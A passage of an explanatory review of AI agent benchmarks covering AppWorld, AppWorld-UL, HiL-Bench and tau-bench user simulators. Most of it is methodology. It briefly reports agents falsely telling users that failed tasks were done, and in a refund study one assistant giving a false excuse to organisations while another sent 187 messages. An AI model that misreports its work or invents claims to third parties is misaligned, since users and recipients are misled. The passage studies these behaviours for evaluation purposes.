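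In another Terminal-Bench test, the researchers added a user message as soon as the agent came across the file, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. The message didn't explicitly permit using the file, so the increase is better explained by agents overlooking the solution than by their refusing to use it, although an agent could take a well-timed question as a hint. Telling the agent to run the file raised use to 95%. This result is less helpful for distinguishing the two explanations, because a user's instruction both draws attention to the file and removes any reason to think it off limits.

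The evidence suggests that agents mostly failed to register the command. This evidence is strongest for GLM-4.7, which almost never mentioned the command. But the tests with the renamed file and the reflection message used Terminal-Bench, and agents ignored the solution most often on AppWorld. A similar test on AppWorld could add a sentence to the help text saying that agents are allowed to use the command. If hardly any agents then used it, refusal would be an unlikely explanation.

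"Curiosity" may also be too broad a term for what the agents lack. An agent that needs to send a text message and scans the list of apps for one that can do so is reading efficiently, and in the ordinary AppWorld every entry it skips is irrelevant. The finding still matters for completion scores, because an agent can pass a large share of AppWorld's tasks while using only what it expected to find in the documentation. The models in the experiment all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

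### Narrow and broad training

Engländer and colleagues trained two versions of Command A to test whether practice on one kind of task makes this worse. They collected successful runs by gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld's training tasks and on a more varied set of terminal tasks, then trained three copies of Command A on each set of runs. They kept only the shortest success from five attempts at each task. This gives clean examples but selects against runs in which the agent stopped to explore.

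The AppWorld-trained version called the solution command in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the terminal-trained version. It did better on single attempts (pass@1), but the terminal-trained version did better over ten attempts (pass@10), at 69.0% compared with 65.8%. The researchers argue that narrow training reduces the range of approaches a model tries, so extra attempts help it less.

The lead on single attempts is solid, since every AppWorld-trained copy beat every terminal-trained copy by at least six points. The evidence for the reversal is much weaker, because the 3.2-point gap amounts to fewer than two of the 57 tasks. The paper's full results also list 66.7% instead of 65.8%, which matches the average of the three copies and narrows the gap. The best AppWorld-trained copy, at 68.4%, did better than the worst terminal-trained one, at 67.3%. On the original AppWorld, without the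 added command, the averages were 62.0% and 64.3%. The AppWorld-trained version clearly gains less from repeated attempts, but whether it ends up behind is uncertain.

The same experiment offers some evidence on whether practice in AppWorld teaches a general skill. After training only on a general mixture of tool-use examples, Command A passed 5.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks. Adding AppWorld runs to the training raised this to 24.8%, close to the 28.0% scored by the version trained on terminal tasks. Training on terminal tasks also raised its AppWorld score, from 0.2% to 34.7%.

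Training on either benchmark therefore largely carries over to the other. But both benchmarks used the same scaffold and the same kind of terminal in this experiment, so the model may have partly learned how to operate that terminal and keep working until the task was done. These models also learned from another model's successful runs, so the result may not hold for CANOPY or LOOP, which learned from their own attempts.

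### Missing and rewritten descriptions

AppWorld documents every operation in a consistent format. Real documentation is often worse. *ToolBench*, a large collection of tools for agents, takes its tools from the online marketplace RapidAPI. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that many of the documents there lack basic elements such as parameter types or a description of what the tool does.

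Agents can fail much more often when tool descriptions are cut short. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a code-writing agent on M3ToolEval, a set of tool-use tasks, after removing the last 25%, 50% or 75% of each tool's description but keeping the names of the tools and their arguments. The success rate was 71.3% with full descriptions and between 35.2% and 37.7% with shortened ones. Since the three cuts had about the same effect, most of what the agent needed was probably in the final quarter, where a writer might put units, exceptions and the form of the result. An agent that reads only AppWorld's one-line summaries would miss similar details.

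Adding information to a tool's documentation doesn't always help agents. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 kinds of information that tool documentation can contain, such as argument types, default values and usage examples. Only the tool's name and a description of its function appeared in all 14 collections they examined, while advice on when to use a tool appeared in two. They then added or removed one kind of information at a time in the documentation for WorkBench, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with 26 tools. These changes raised or lowered the success rate by 6.34 points on average.

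For 12 of the 17 kinds of change, whether scores rose or fell depended on the model. For example, removing the labels that mark arguments as optional lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 7.5 points. The researchers conclude that no fixed documentation suits every agent. That may be true, but chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If each change moved each model's score up or down at random, the three models would disagree on about 13 of the 17 kinds.

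Two effects look more dependable because they held in all three of the task areas that the paper reports in detail. Stating the conditions and restrictions on a call improved GPT-4o's results by between 0.75 and 11.25 points, and removing the label for a tool's general area of use lowered them by between 3.75 and 13.75 points.

The same paper presents a system that rewrites documentation automatically. It runs an agent on tasks with known answers, has a language model study the failures, and adds, removes or rewords information until the agent does better. Across WorkBench and a second benchmark, this raised the success rate by a relative 96%. The gain shows how much performance can depend on the documentation, even when the model and tools stay the same. The revised documentation resembles ASSAY's written advice in that it draws on one agent's failures on one benchmark's tasks.

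Better documentation may also fix only the easiest errors. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) compared prose documentation with schemas, which list a call's arguments and their types in a fixed format. The schemas reduced badly formed calls, but the agent completed no tasks in any condition. The pilot tested one model on tasks that were evidently too hard for it, so it can't show whether well-formed calls would lead to more success on easier tasks.

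### Documentation that the agent no longer reads

Good documentation doesn't help an agent that relies on what it has already learned about a tool instead of checking. Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for people invited to an event was called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. An agent first completed a task with one version and then received a similar task with either the same version or the other. A third group had no earlier task. Agents could always find the current documentation with one search.

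The services did not report errors. For example, if an agent wrote `attendees` after the field had been renamed `guests`, the calendar returned a success response and stored an event with no invitees.

With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. The 49% comes from runs in which the tool's definition, which the agent could already see, listed the new field. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent finished by telling the user that the task was done.

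Experience mattered even more when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it defined priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was most urgent. In these cases, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, mostly when their default guess was right. Experience with the current version raised success to 100%, and experience with the old version lowered it to 23%.

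The main reason is that experienced agents stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of experienced agents did, whether or not their experience was still valid. Xu and colleagues tested six models over more than 12,000 runs and preregistered most of their predictions for the complete documentation. The effect is therefore well established, although the services were much simpler than AppWorld's apps.

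LOOP's model read more documentation after a great deal of practice, but this doesn't contradict the calendar experiment, because the two involved different kinds of experience. LOOP changed the model's weights by rewarding runs that passed, and each run began with an empty history. In the calendar experiment, the model could copy the earlier call from the conversation.

Many AppWorld scaffolds put a worked example in the prompt, which is closer to the second case. Xu and colleagues found that most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared when they wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the interface. Agents copied the check along with the call. An AppWorld agent that looks up each operation before using it may therefore be following the example in its prompt, and the same model might read much less documentation with a different prompt.

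## Experiments in which the agent must ask the supervisor

In the original AppWorld, the instruction and the apps contain everything the agent needs. AppWorld-UL (for "user in the loop"), which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, withholds some of that information so that only the supervisor has it. Documentation can show an agent how to return an Amazon order, for example, but not which of two shirts its supervisor wants to send back. The agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong, and then ask.

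### Three changes to one errand

Each AppWorld-UL task starts as an ordinary AppWorld task with a working solution. The researchers change the instruction, the data in the apps or the final checks, and store what only the supervisor knows as question-answer pairs. Because they create the gap in the agent's information, they know which question it should ask.

Suppose the supervisor wants to return a Nike shirt bought on January 15 and buy it in a larger size. To make the task underspecified, the researchers shorten the description to "the shirt I bought last week" and make sure the order history contains several shirts from that week. The stored answer is that the supervisor means the Nike one.

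The experimenters make the task infeasible by removing the larger size from stock. The agent has to report this, and the stored answer gives an alternative, such as keeping the original shirt. The final checks then test whether the agent achieved the new goal.

The task requires approval when the experimenters raise the price, because the supervisor's instruction says to check before buying if the price has gone up. The agent could complete the purchase, but it should wait for an answer. In the published examples, the instruction states when to seek approval, so these tasks mostly test whether an agent remembers and applies a rule. They are a weaker test of whether it would recognise a risky purchase by itself.

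Some tasks combine these changes. In one, the supervisor wants a phone alarm five days before a holiday flight, and wants the agent to ask about extra alarms if the flight leaves in the morning. There are two flights that week, the alarm time has already passed, and the right flight leaves at 7:00. The agent has to ask which flight the supervisor means, report that the alarm time has passed, and mention the early departure. It then learns that the supervisor often oversleeps and wants three alarms, five minutes apart.

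The benchmark has 516 tasks. Of these, 306 involve one type of interaction and come from three versions of each of 34 AppWorld scenarios. Another 186 combine two types, and 24 combine all three. An earlier abstract by Chen and colleagues covers only the 306 single-type tasks and reports a best score of 38.2%, for GPT-5. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 is its 52.9% average on single-type tasks, rather than its overall score of 41.8%.

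### Messages to the supervisor

The agent asks a question by calling a new operation in the supervisor app, `message_supervisor`. A language model plays the supervisor. Before replying, it must work out which stored pair, if any, the question matches. If one matches, it gives the stored answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it tells the agent to decide or find out for itself. It also refuses to explain logins or APIs, which the agent can look up.

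Interactive task goal completion (I-TGC) is the percentage of tasks in which the final state passes every check and the agent asked every required question. Interactive scenario goal completion (I-SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which every task meets this standard. An agent that guesses correctly and returns the Nike shirt without asking would pass under AppWorld's ordinary score but fail under the interactive one.

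The prompt tells agents to ask when there are several ways to complete a task, when an instruction conflicts with common sense, and when an action would use substantial resources. It also includes a worked example in which the agent asks two questions. However, the same prompt tells agents to work "fully autonomously" and says that the task is doable, which could discourage them from reporting a problem. The scores therefore measure how well agents recognise situations they have been told to look for, not how often the same models would ask without those instructions.

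### Scores by type of interaction

The table gives I-TGC in percent for three code-writing agents.

| Model | Infeasible | Underspecified | Needs approval | Several types | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 58.8 | 25.7 | 41.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.0 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 20.9 | 38.9 |

On whole scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 30.2%, GPT-5.5 23.5% and GLM 5.1 21.2%.

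Underspecified tasks were the hardest of the three single types for every model in the table. Opus 4.7 asked 81.4% of the required questions on infeasible tasks but only 61.8% on underspecified ones, and GPT-5.5 asked 80.4% and 51.0%. This is probably because an infeasible task tends to produce a visible problem. In one, the agent has to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist, and the app returns an error. In an underspecified task where two workout notes fit the supervisor's description, the agent can attach the wrong one without any call failing.

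The tasks with several types require 2.5 questions on average, so the agent has more chances to miss one. Their scenario scores are even lower, at 21.3% for Opus 4.7 and 10.6% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are consistent with 47 scenarios, or between four and five tasks in each, compared with the usual three. The additional tasks make a complete scenario harder to pass, even for an equally good agent.

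### Supplying or withholding the answers

Low scores could mean that agents are bad at asking, or that the altered tasks are harder. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in two further conditions. In one, the prompt contained all the stored questions and answers from the start. In the other, the supervisor refused to answer anything.

| Condition | Tasks passed (%) | Scenarios passed (%) |
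|---|---|---|
| Original AppWorld tasks | 85.3 | 70.6 |
| Altered tasks, answers supplied | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Altered tasks, agent must ask | 41.8 | 23.5 |
| Altered tasks, answers withheld | 12.8 | 2.3 |

Supplying the answers raised the task score by 36 points, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the interaction. But a stored pair such as "this email address doesn't exist" spares the agent from having to discover the problem, as well as from writing a question. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, because only the condition in which the agent must ask requires particular questions, while the others count any run that reaches the right final state.

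Even with the answers supplied, GPT-5.5 scored seven points lower than on the original tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because some changes add work as well as a question. For example, one moves the supervisor's liked songs into a playlist called "favorites", which the agent then has to find. They suggest the score may also be lower because the agent has to combine information from the instruction with a separate list of questions and answers.

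With the answers withheld, GPT-5.5 still passed 25 of the 102 underspecified tasks (24.5%). An agent can easily guess which of two notes is meant, which is a good reason to have the interactive score. GPT-5.5 passed only 8.8% of the infeasible tasks, where the supervisor's alternative is usually harder to predict.

### Good questions and failed tasks

Chen and colleagues also compared the questions in passed and failed runs. Recall is the share of the required questions that the agent asked, and precision is the share of its questions that matched a stored pair. Across the models, passed runs had 100% recall and 80% to 91% precision, while failed runs had 37% to 40% recall and 40% to 47% precision.

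The 100% may be true by definition, since a run can't pass the interactive score without asking every required question. GPT-5.5's successes without any answers suggest that at least a few runs would reach the right final state by guessing. The low recall in failed runs is more informative, although a hard task could lead an agent both to miss a question and to make other mistakes.

Agents often fail to complete a task even after asking the right question. On infeasible tasks, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 both asked 81.4% of the required questions, but Opus completed 61.8% of the tasks and Kimi 41.2%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro both asked 80.4%, but completed 61.8% and 34.3% of the tasks, respectively. I-TGC therefore still depends heavily on the ability to use the apps, which an agent needs to carry out the new instruction after reporting a problem.

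Chen and colleagues describe five kinds of error, without counting how often each one occurs:

- The agent doesn't notice that anything is missing or impossible, and continues as if the task were normal.
- It notices the problem but makes up the missing information.
- It asks for help in a vague or misdirected way, so the supervisor can't tell what it needs.
- It gets a useful answer but forgets a requirement from the original instruction.
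- It asks several questions at once and applies an answer to the wrong one.

In the last two, the agent asks the right question but makes a mistake afterwards. Teaching a model to ask more often wouldn't correct these mistakes, and agents that asked more questions didn't consistently score higher.

### Checks on the simulated supervisor

A supervisor that gives wrong answers could make a good agent fail. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 supervisor replies from GPT-5.5's runs on the single-type tasks and judged whether a person with the same knowledge would have replied similarly. They found four wrong replies, or 1.3%. This error rate is low, but the review didn't include tasks with several types of interaction, in which the supervisor has to keep track of more answers.

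They also ran the GPT-5.5 agent with three different models as the supervisor. The agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. The standard deviation is only 2.2 points, and part of that may be variation between runs. But the 5.3-point range is larger than the gap between the GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 agents, so researchers should use the same supervisor model when they compare agents with similar scores.

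Both checks test whether the simulation follows its stored answers. Whether real people would answer so clearly is a separate matter.

### Whether required questions are fair

An agent can fail I-TGC even when its final state is perfect, so the required questions should be ones that a sensible assistant would ask, and many are. If the supervisor wants kites and sleeping pads delivered in time for a trip but doesn't say when the trip is, the agent needs the date. If the supervisor mentions "Lucas" and two Spotify artists have that first name, it would be careless to guess which one is meant.

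Other cases are more doubtful. In one task, the agent must check whether a newly emailed Amazon discount code is better than the one already applied to the cart. The two give the same discount. A reasonable agent could keep the current code and place the order, but the benchmark requires it to report the tie, after which the supervisor remembers a third code. Nothing in the apps suggests that this code exists.

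In another task, the agent must forward an invitation to the one coworker the supervisor forgot. There are five candidates, and the stored pairs contain a separate question about each. An agent that asks about the right person first has no reason to ask about the other four, so a score that requires all five questions would penalise it for being efficient or lucky.

Chen and colleagues measure only recall, so extra questions don't lower an agent's score. This avoids unfairly penalising reasonable questions, which would be hard to list in full because AppWorld tasks often have several valid solutions. However, it also means that agents aren't penalised for pestering the supervisor. One task is designed so that no approval is necessary, because all the coffee makers that fit the request are cheap enough. If the agent asks anyway, the supervisor says that it didn't need to, but the question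 doesn't make the run fail.

Calculating how each question affects the outcome is a stricter way to decide which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) describes 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and uses optimisation software to determine whether each missing fact would change the best plan. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similarly worded facts that didn't. The agents seem to have had only a weak sense of what they needed to know, which a recall score alone wouldn't show. The method would be harder to apply to AppWorld, because many choices there depend on the supervisor's preferences and have no best answer that software could calculate.

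### HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures the same skill in software repairs and database queries. Each of its 300 tasks contains three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. For example, the agent might have to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent can ask questions by calling `ask_human()`. A language model returns the stored answer if the question targets a particular blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

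The rules for choosing blockers are stricter than AppWorld-UL's. Each blocker must be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have one clear answer that is practically impossible to guess or find elsewhere. A task qualifies only if reference models pass it no more than 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passes it close to 90% of the time with all the answers. Many choices between two notes or two flights would fail the rule against guessing. These rules make a failure easier to interpret, but they exclude many everyday ambiguities that a person would also expect the agent to ask about.

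HiL-Bench also counts unnecessary questions. Its Ask-F1 score combines precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%.

Four models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of HiL-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) when they were given all the information. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. GPT-5.5 fell much less on AppWorld-UL, from 78.1% to 41.8%, but HiL-Bench tasks contain more gaps and the agent has to resolve all of them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers. If it had the same independent chance with each one, it would resolve all four blockers in a task in about 14% of attempts. An agent that asks most of the right questions can therefore still have a low pass rate.

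Newer models do much better. By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, apparently also for pass@3. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the original paper, since Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two best models overall on AppWorld-UL, have only 41.7% and 39.7% on the same leaderboard, so AppWorld-UL's published scores probably understate what current agents can do.

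Some of this improvement may come from training models to ask. In the HiL-Bench paper, researchers rewarded Qwen3-32B for each relevant question and for the share of blockers it resolved, and penalised it slightly for irrelevant or repeated questions. Its Ask-F1 on new database tasks rose from 18% to 46%. A version trained only on software repairs reached 30% on the same database tasks, which suggests the skill is at least partly general. Each test used only 30 tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain.

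### Instructions and scaffolds

Agents' willingness to ask also depends on the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial coding tools. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had a pass@3 of 7%. Telling it that it must ask, and would fail otherwise, helped raise this to 53%. The best set of instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, raised its score only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code, which did little for Codex. AppWorld-UL gives every model the same instructions about asking, so some of the differences between models may reflect how well those instructions suit them.

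*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information. How often agents asked for clarification varied more between scaffolds than between models. The agents got no replies, so the researchers estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a request with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. By this estimate, asking would let agents complete many tasks they had left unfinished but would prevent few violations of restrictions.

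The likely reason is that an agent can complete a task without knowing about a restriction. Compared with runs that had full information, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only 2 points when a restriction was unclear or missing. In the second case, however, the share of runs that obeyed all the restrictions fell by 73 points. It is debatable how much to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it about, but the result shows a limit of AppWorld-UL's approval tasks. Those tasks state the rule, so they can't test whether an agent would ask before doing something that its supervisor never thought to forbid.

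AppWorld-UL's infeasible tasks have a similar limit, because the supervisor can always offer another goal. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) asked six assistants to get a £350 train refund after the claim period had ended, with no alternative goal. Simulated recipients answered all their messages. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim.

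## Comparisons of simulated users with people

In AppWorld-UL and the τ-bench family, a language model plays the person the agent works for, so an agent that scores well might not do as well with real people. The original AppWorld doesn't have this problem because its tasks involve no conversation. AppWorld-UL limits the problem by restricting the simulated supervisor to stored answers. A simulated τ-bench customer has much more freedom over what to say, when to say it and when to stop. Nearly all the comparisons with people use τ-bench.

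### 451 people in the customer's role

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer. Three people attempted each of 165 shop and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The participants read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey about it. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

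In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and nothing else. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. The same differences appear across all the tasks:

| Messages from the customer that | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
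|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulators also tended to offer information before the agent asked for it. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Its messages also sounded far more certain than people's.

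People objected more bluntly than simulated users did. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours with word lists and text patterns, so the figures are approximate. Their counts of complaints and changes of approach also include messages that didn't follow a mistake by the agent.

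The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the user. It passed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent passed fewer tasks with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people, but they attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions.

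The size of the gap depends heavily on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference in success rate between each simulator and people, which they call calibration error. It was 33.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Different groups of people also differed from each other by 8.1 points, so the best simulators predicted the success rate about as well as another group of people would. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's conversations were among the least human-like in the study, so a simulator can apparently produce roughly the right success rate even when it talks quite unlike a person.

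The human figure may also be a little high because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly. This excludes the most careless participants.

### The automatic reward and people's ratings

τ-bench's automatic reward often disagreed with the participants. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, or about 127 of 180. They also judged 33% of the passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same for passes and failures.

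These disagreements don't necessarily mean that the reward is wrong, since it measures whether the agent made the specified changes, while participants rated how they felt about the result. A participant who overlooks a condition in the instructions may get what they asked for and leave satisfied even though the database doesn't match the expected result. Some of the passes that participants rated as failures were probably correct refusals. One survey answer was that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with this answer had passed.

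Language models didn't predict the ratings well either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

### Task difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues compared people with simulated customers on 18 τ-bench shop tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of the 18. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, defined by age and by dialect or country, although they found only 22 for one group.

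The agent's average success rate was similar with simulated customers (50.0%) and with participants in the United States (45.2%), but the differences were larger for some groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers was 60%.

We would expect part of the result for the hardest tasks by chance. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts, so some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. Rerunning the simulator on the same tasks would show how much of the gap remains. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but that result comes from only three tasks.

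Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find out who caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studies only simulated failures could therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping it recover from a customer's mistakes. However, some of the human mistakes may come from role-playing. Someone playing a customer can forget a detail that a real customer would probably remember, such as that the replacement skateboard must be bamboo.

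### Dialect and age

The study's American participants were white people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table shows the agent's success rate with each group and the simulated customer's calibration error.

| Everyday English | Ages 18–34 (%) | Ages 35–54 (%) | Ages 55+ (%) | All ages (%) | Calibration error, all ages (points) |
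|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE | 41.0 | 39.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 20.3 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, at nearly 19 points, but the older AAVE group had only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

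The cause of the dialect gap is less clear. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for AAVE speakers (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%), which may mean it misunderstood them. But the two groups' messages were similar in length, politeness and number of questions. The study also can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups, and it didn't measure how much participants used AAVE in the chat.

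The calibration errors also need careful interpretation, because the simulator's results are the same for every group. When it overestimates success, a group with lower success automatically gets a larger error. Small samples also inflate the measure. The 22 older AAVE speakers had about 15 conversations at each difficulty level, which gives each success rate a standard error of about 12 points, so even a perfect simulator would seem somewhat inaccurate for this group. The more secure finding is that one simulated customer can't represent two groups whose success rates differ by 11 points.

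### Changing only the simulator

A benchmark's score can also change when a different model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran their GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks with four simulators, three times each. The agent passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be better at the role, or its training data may have included τ-bench tasks.

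Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found a wider range. They tested seven simulators with a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from the shop, airline, telecom and banking domains. The agent's success rate, averaged over the four domains, ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4 mini as the customer to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the shop tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%.

Each simulator attempted each task only once, so some of this variation is noise, but a 30-point range on 114 shop tasks is far too large to be mostly chance. By comparison, the five best models on the shop leaderboard are less than six points apart. Readers therefore can't use τ-bench scores to tell which of two agents is better if different models played their customers.

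In contrast, *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, found that one agent's results varied only slightly when different models simulated the user. The benchmark's simulated user broke the rules of the interaction in 4 of 50 tasks, for example by approving several things at once, but in none after the researchers specified the order in which it should act.

### When the simulated user makes a mistake

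Jain and Sandhu also graded the simulated customers. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into about six criteria, such as not inventing information, and then checked whether the customer met them in each conversation. The customer broke at least one criterion in 24.4% of the runs that the agent completed successfully.

Some of these breaches help the agent. The most common one was giving information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions told the customer not to do. One telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent then didn't have to find out who was calling, which is part of the task. In successful runs where the customer disclosed information early, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. Early disclosure rarely decided whether a run passed. Runs with it had a success rate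 only 4.3 points lower on average, and whether the rate was lower or higher varied by simulator and domain.

Other breaches lower the agent's success rate, which was 51.5 points lower when the customer abandoned the goal, ended the conversation too soon or accepted an inadequate result. False reports can also mislead an agent. In one phone repair, Gemma 26B, playing the customer, said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool. The agent passed anyway, but another might have believed the customer and looked for the fault elsewhere.

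The 24.4% therefore mostly measures how often the agent passed a different, and often easier, conversation than the task's designers intended, not the share of passes that were undeserved. This difference isn't visible in the success rate. On telecom tasks, the agent passed 94.7% with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

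Estimates of simulator error vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found only 4 of 194 banking conversations with simulator errors that could make a correct agent fail. For *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the conversations. In one set of results with the simulator that the researchers eventually chose, 62.8% of conversations had some error by the simulated customer, and 23.9% had an error that affected the result.

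Model judges also miss errors. Jain and Sandhu found 54 telecom conversations in which the customer failed to perform a required action on the phone, and Claude had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

### Customers who digress or lose patience

The human studies change many things at once, so they can't show which behaviour makes an agent fail. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied one behaviour at a time. Its simulated customers asked for services the agent couldn't provide, chatted about unrelated subjects, became angry, or sent very short or unfinished messages.

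The researchers wanted agents to fail because of the customer's behaviour, not because they lacked information. They broke each customer's goal into pieces, tracked which ones the customer had mentioned, and made the customer supply the rest before leaving. A separate model then checked the conversation, and the researchers reran it if anything was missing. The table gives success rates on 157 τ-bench tasks, averaged over four attempts.

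| Agent | Cooperative (%) | Unavailable service (%) | Digressing (%) | Impatient (%) | Incomplete messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Digressions lowered the average success rate the most, by about seven points. The customer complained whenever the agent ignored a remark, and these exchanges used up the agent's 30-step limit. Anger had less effect, although agents apologised much more to angry customers.

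Incomplete messages had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 mini's performance. This suggests that people's short messages aren't enough to explain why agents do worse with people than with simulated users, at least if the missing details eventually arrive. But real customers may never supply those details, a case Shim and colleagues deliberately excluded.

Short messages had a larger effect on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings, where Qwen3-30B's success rate fell from 48.3% to 26.1%. Agents there had to look up the APIs, as in AppWorld, and they more often invented arguments that weren't in the documentation when messages were incomplete.

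The study shows how these behaviours can affect agents from 2025, but not how often real customers behave this way. Nine annotators preferred the new simulator's conversations to those of a simpler one in about 70% of comparisons. Both simulators were told to be difficult, and the annotators didn't compare either with real customers.

### Attempts to make simulators more human

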